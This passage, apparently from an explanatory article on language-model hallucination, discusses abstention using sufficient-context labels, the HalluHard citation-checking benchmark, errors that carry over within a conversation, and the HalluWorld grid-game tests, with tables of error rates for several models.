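Here "sufficient" is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 otherwise. The numbers a, b and c come from fitting the formula to answers already known to be true or false, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The system withholds the answer if this probability is above a chosen threshold. A hospital could set a lower threshold than a fiction writer would and accept more refusals.

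To estimate an open model's confidence in its answers, the researchers drew 20 answers to each question and had the model judge repeatedly whether they were right. This would have cost too much with commercial models, so the researchers asked them to give their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

Adding the label increased the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%, compared with using confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was over 5% when the model answered about 70% of the questions. The label did not help Gemma 2 27B on Musique, where the fitted value of c was zero. That model got only 18.4% of the questions right, so there were few correct answers to pick out.

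These improvements are modest. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 70% of those right, it gives 21 false answers. Raising its accuracy on those questions to 75% would remove three or four of those errors.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on examples that had "I don't know" in place of the true answer. The models still gave false answers more often than they abstained, and Mistral abstained more but gave fewer correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues had much better results with such labels, perhaps because they used them only for facts the model had failed to recall. A model may still be able to answer from memory when the passages are insufficient, so training it on labels based only on the passages can make it decline questions it could answer.

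### Cited claims checked against their sources

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard for open-ended requests, because search had made short factual questions too easy. It starts from 950 questions, 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. After the model answers, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The model has to support its factual claims with sources, except in programming, where citations are rare.

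An automated judge then extracts individual claims from the answers, searches for the cited sources, downloads their full text where it can (including PDFs), selects the most relevant passages and checks whether they support each claim. Earlier judges read only search-engine snippets, which often leave out the relevant passage.

In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail, either because the source is wrong or because it doesn't support the claim. In programming, it is the share of answers that contain at least one error such as a non-existent package or function. The average therefore combines two different measures. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 starting questions in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per answer.

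| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The largest gains were in research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

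More reasoning sometimes helped more than search. GPT-5.2's rate in law was 25.7% at its highest reasoning setting without search, lower than either model's rate with search. More reasoning did not help Claude Opus 4.5 in the same way, and its rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

A true claim with the wrong source also fails, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the claims are false. The judge also makes mistakes. The researchers compared it with two people who had checked just over 120 claims from ten answers about research. The judge agreed with them 97% of the time on whether a source was correct, but only 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported the claim. The true rates could easily be a few points higher or lower. All the models in the table date from 2025, and newer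 ones may do better.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

A model can cite a paper that doesn't exist, or cite a real one for something it doesn't contain. Fan and colleagues give an example of the second error, the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real and the reference is correct, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

The researchers published separate rates for wrong sources and unsupported claims in the research field. Most claims with a wrong source also counted as unsupported, so the two rates overlap. Subtracting the rate for wrong sources from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source which does not support them:

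| Model | Source missing or wrongly described | Source correct, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% |

Web search eliminated most of the wrong sources for both models. Among claims that cited a correct source, the share that the source did not support fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's share fell because many more of its claims now cited a correct source. The unsupported claims with a correct source hardly changed as a share of all its claims.

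Fan and colleagues think that details are harder than sources because a paper's title appears in many places online, while its details may appear only in the full text. Li gave a similar explanation for why models are better at giving the names of famous places than their founding years. Search does not necessarily solve this, because the models could not open PDFs directly from the search results. A model that has found only a paper's title and abstract has related context, but not enough to answer a question about the paper's methods.

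The models used different sources, which may also explain part of the gap between them. Claude cited more encyclopaedias and similar reference works, whereas GPT cited more research papers.

The same distinction applies to programming, where models invented functions more often than packages. For example, a model may correctly choose the Python package pandas and then call a pandas function that doesn't exist.

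Unsupported claims are also much harder for users to catch than invented papers. Anyone can discover an invented paper by searching for its title, but checking whether a source supports a claim means reading the source. The two people who checked the ten answers needed about ten hours.

### Errors that return later in the conversation

In the fields that required citations, hallucination rates rose from one answer to the next. A model writes each answer with the whole conversation in its context, including its own earlier mistakes. If its first answer cites an invented court case, it becomes more likely to name that case again, because the name is now part of the text it uses to predict the next answer. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later, depending on the model and field.

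The invented case can count as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition. If the user asks which case supports the argument, the conversation contains a plausible answer, and the definition doesn't require that answer to be true. A model that relies faithfully on its context will therefore repeat the error.

Repeated references may explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions often ask for more detail, and detailed questions may be harder even after a perfect first answer. Replacing the model's first answer with a correct one and asking the same follow-ups could separate the two effects. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to requests narrowing from building a whole program to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to invent things.

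### When the text defines the whole world

When a model with search gives a wrong answer, it can be hard to tell whether it lacked the right document or misread it. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, avoided this problem by building small worlds in which a program records everything that is true. Their main test uses a game on a grid, with rooms, objects, doors, fire and floods. A model reads descriptions of what a player has observed, then answers questions about them. The test has 839 questions on 33 levels, and the program marks the answers.

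The table shows the share of false answers by type of question:

| What the question requires | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the current scene | 0.4% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| Remembering earlier scenes | 5.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 17.2% |
| Working out causes and effects | 25.3% | 20.1% | 25.2% | 29.0% |
| Recognising when the answer is unknown | 0.1% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
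| Combining several of these | 2.7% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 11.3% |
| All questions | 5.0% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 12.6% |

The strongest models almost never misreported what was directly in front of them. Most of their errors came from predicting what would happen next, such as where a fire would spread. Reasoning made Claude Opus 4.6 better at reading scenes but worse at predicting effects.

Whether such errors are hallucinations depends on the definition. Liu and colleagues count any claim that is false in the game's world, while Fan and colleagues exclude faulty reasoning. An incorrect prediction about a fire is very different from an invented birthday, because the text gave the model everything it needed to predict correctly. The 25% for GPT-5.5 is therefore evidence that models can make mistakes even when given all the relevant facts, but it is not evidence that GPT-5.5 invents a quarter of the facts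 it lacks.

The low rates for unknown answers contrast with Joren and colleagues' results. It probably helped that this test included "can't determine" among the accepted answers and used short, orderly scenes. The models were worse at declining at the right times on a second set of 529 questions, based on logs of real software work that were often 30,000 to 60,000 characters long. The researchers cut text from the middle of the longest logs, which may have removed the evidence for some answers.

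Some levels of the game contain notice boards or signposts with false information. Models tended to rely on these over what the player had directly observed, although the rules gave priority to the player's observations. The same tendency would be a problem with web search, where false claims can be worded as confidently as true ones.

The layout of the text also affected accuracy. GPT-5.5's error rate was 1.1% when the scene appeared as a written list of objects and 3.1% when it appeared as a map drawn with characters. For GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, the rates were 19% and 40%. Some failures that look like missing knowledge may therefore occur because the model misreads tables or diagrams.

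### What search cannot find

For a system that uses search, the share of questions that receive a false answer is

F = s × e₁ + (1 − s) × e₀

where s is the share of questions with sufficient context, e₁ is the rate of false answers to those questions, and e₀ is the rate for the rest. Better retrieval raises s, but s can never exceed the share of questions that the available documents can answer.

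Suppose that documents somewhere on the web answer 90 of 100 questions and the search finds sufficient context for 80. If the model answers falsely in 5% of those cases and 50% of the others, it gives 4 + 10 = 14 false answers. These changes would reduce the total:

| Change | Questions with sufficient context | False-answer rate without it | False answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50% | 14 |
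| Perfect retrieval | 90 | 50% | 9.5 |
| More abstention | 80 | 10% | 6 |
| Both | 90 | 10% | 5.5 |

With these made-up numbers, teaching the model to decline helps more than a perfect search engine would. This comparison would change if the search missed most of the documents that contain answers.

A question about a birthday that nobody has recorded is one of the ten that no search can answer. The search may still return related text, such as interviews with the person, film credits and other dates. Joren and colleagues found that this kind of text made the models they tested less likely to decline to answer. The search may also return a page with a false date from another model, which would count as sufficient context under their definition.

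A model working from memory has little way to tell whether a birthday is obscure or was never published. A thorough search that finds pages about the person but no date gives the model a good reason to decline, though the date may exist in an archive the search did not cover. The results with Gemini 3.8 Flash suggest that a clear instruction can get some models to leave the date blank.
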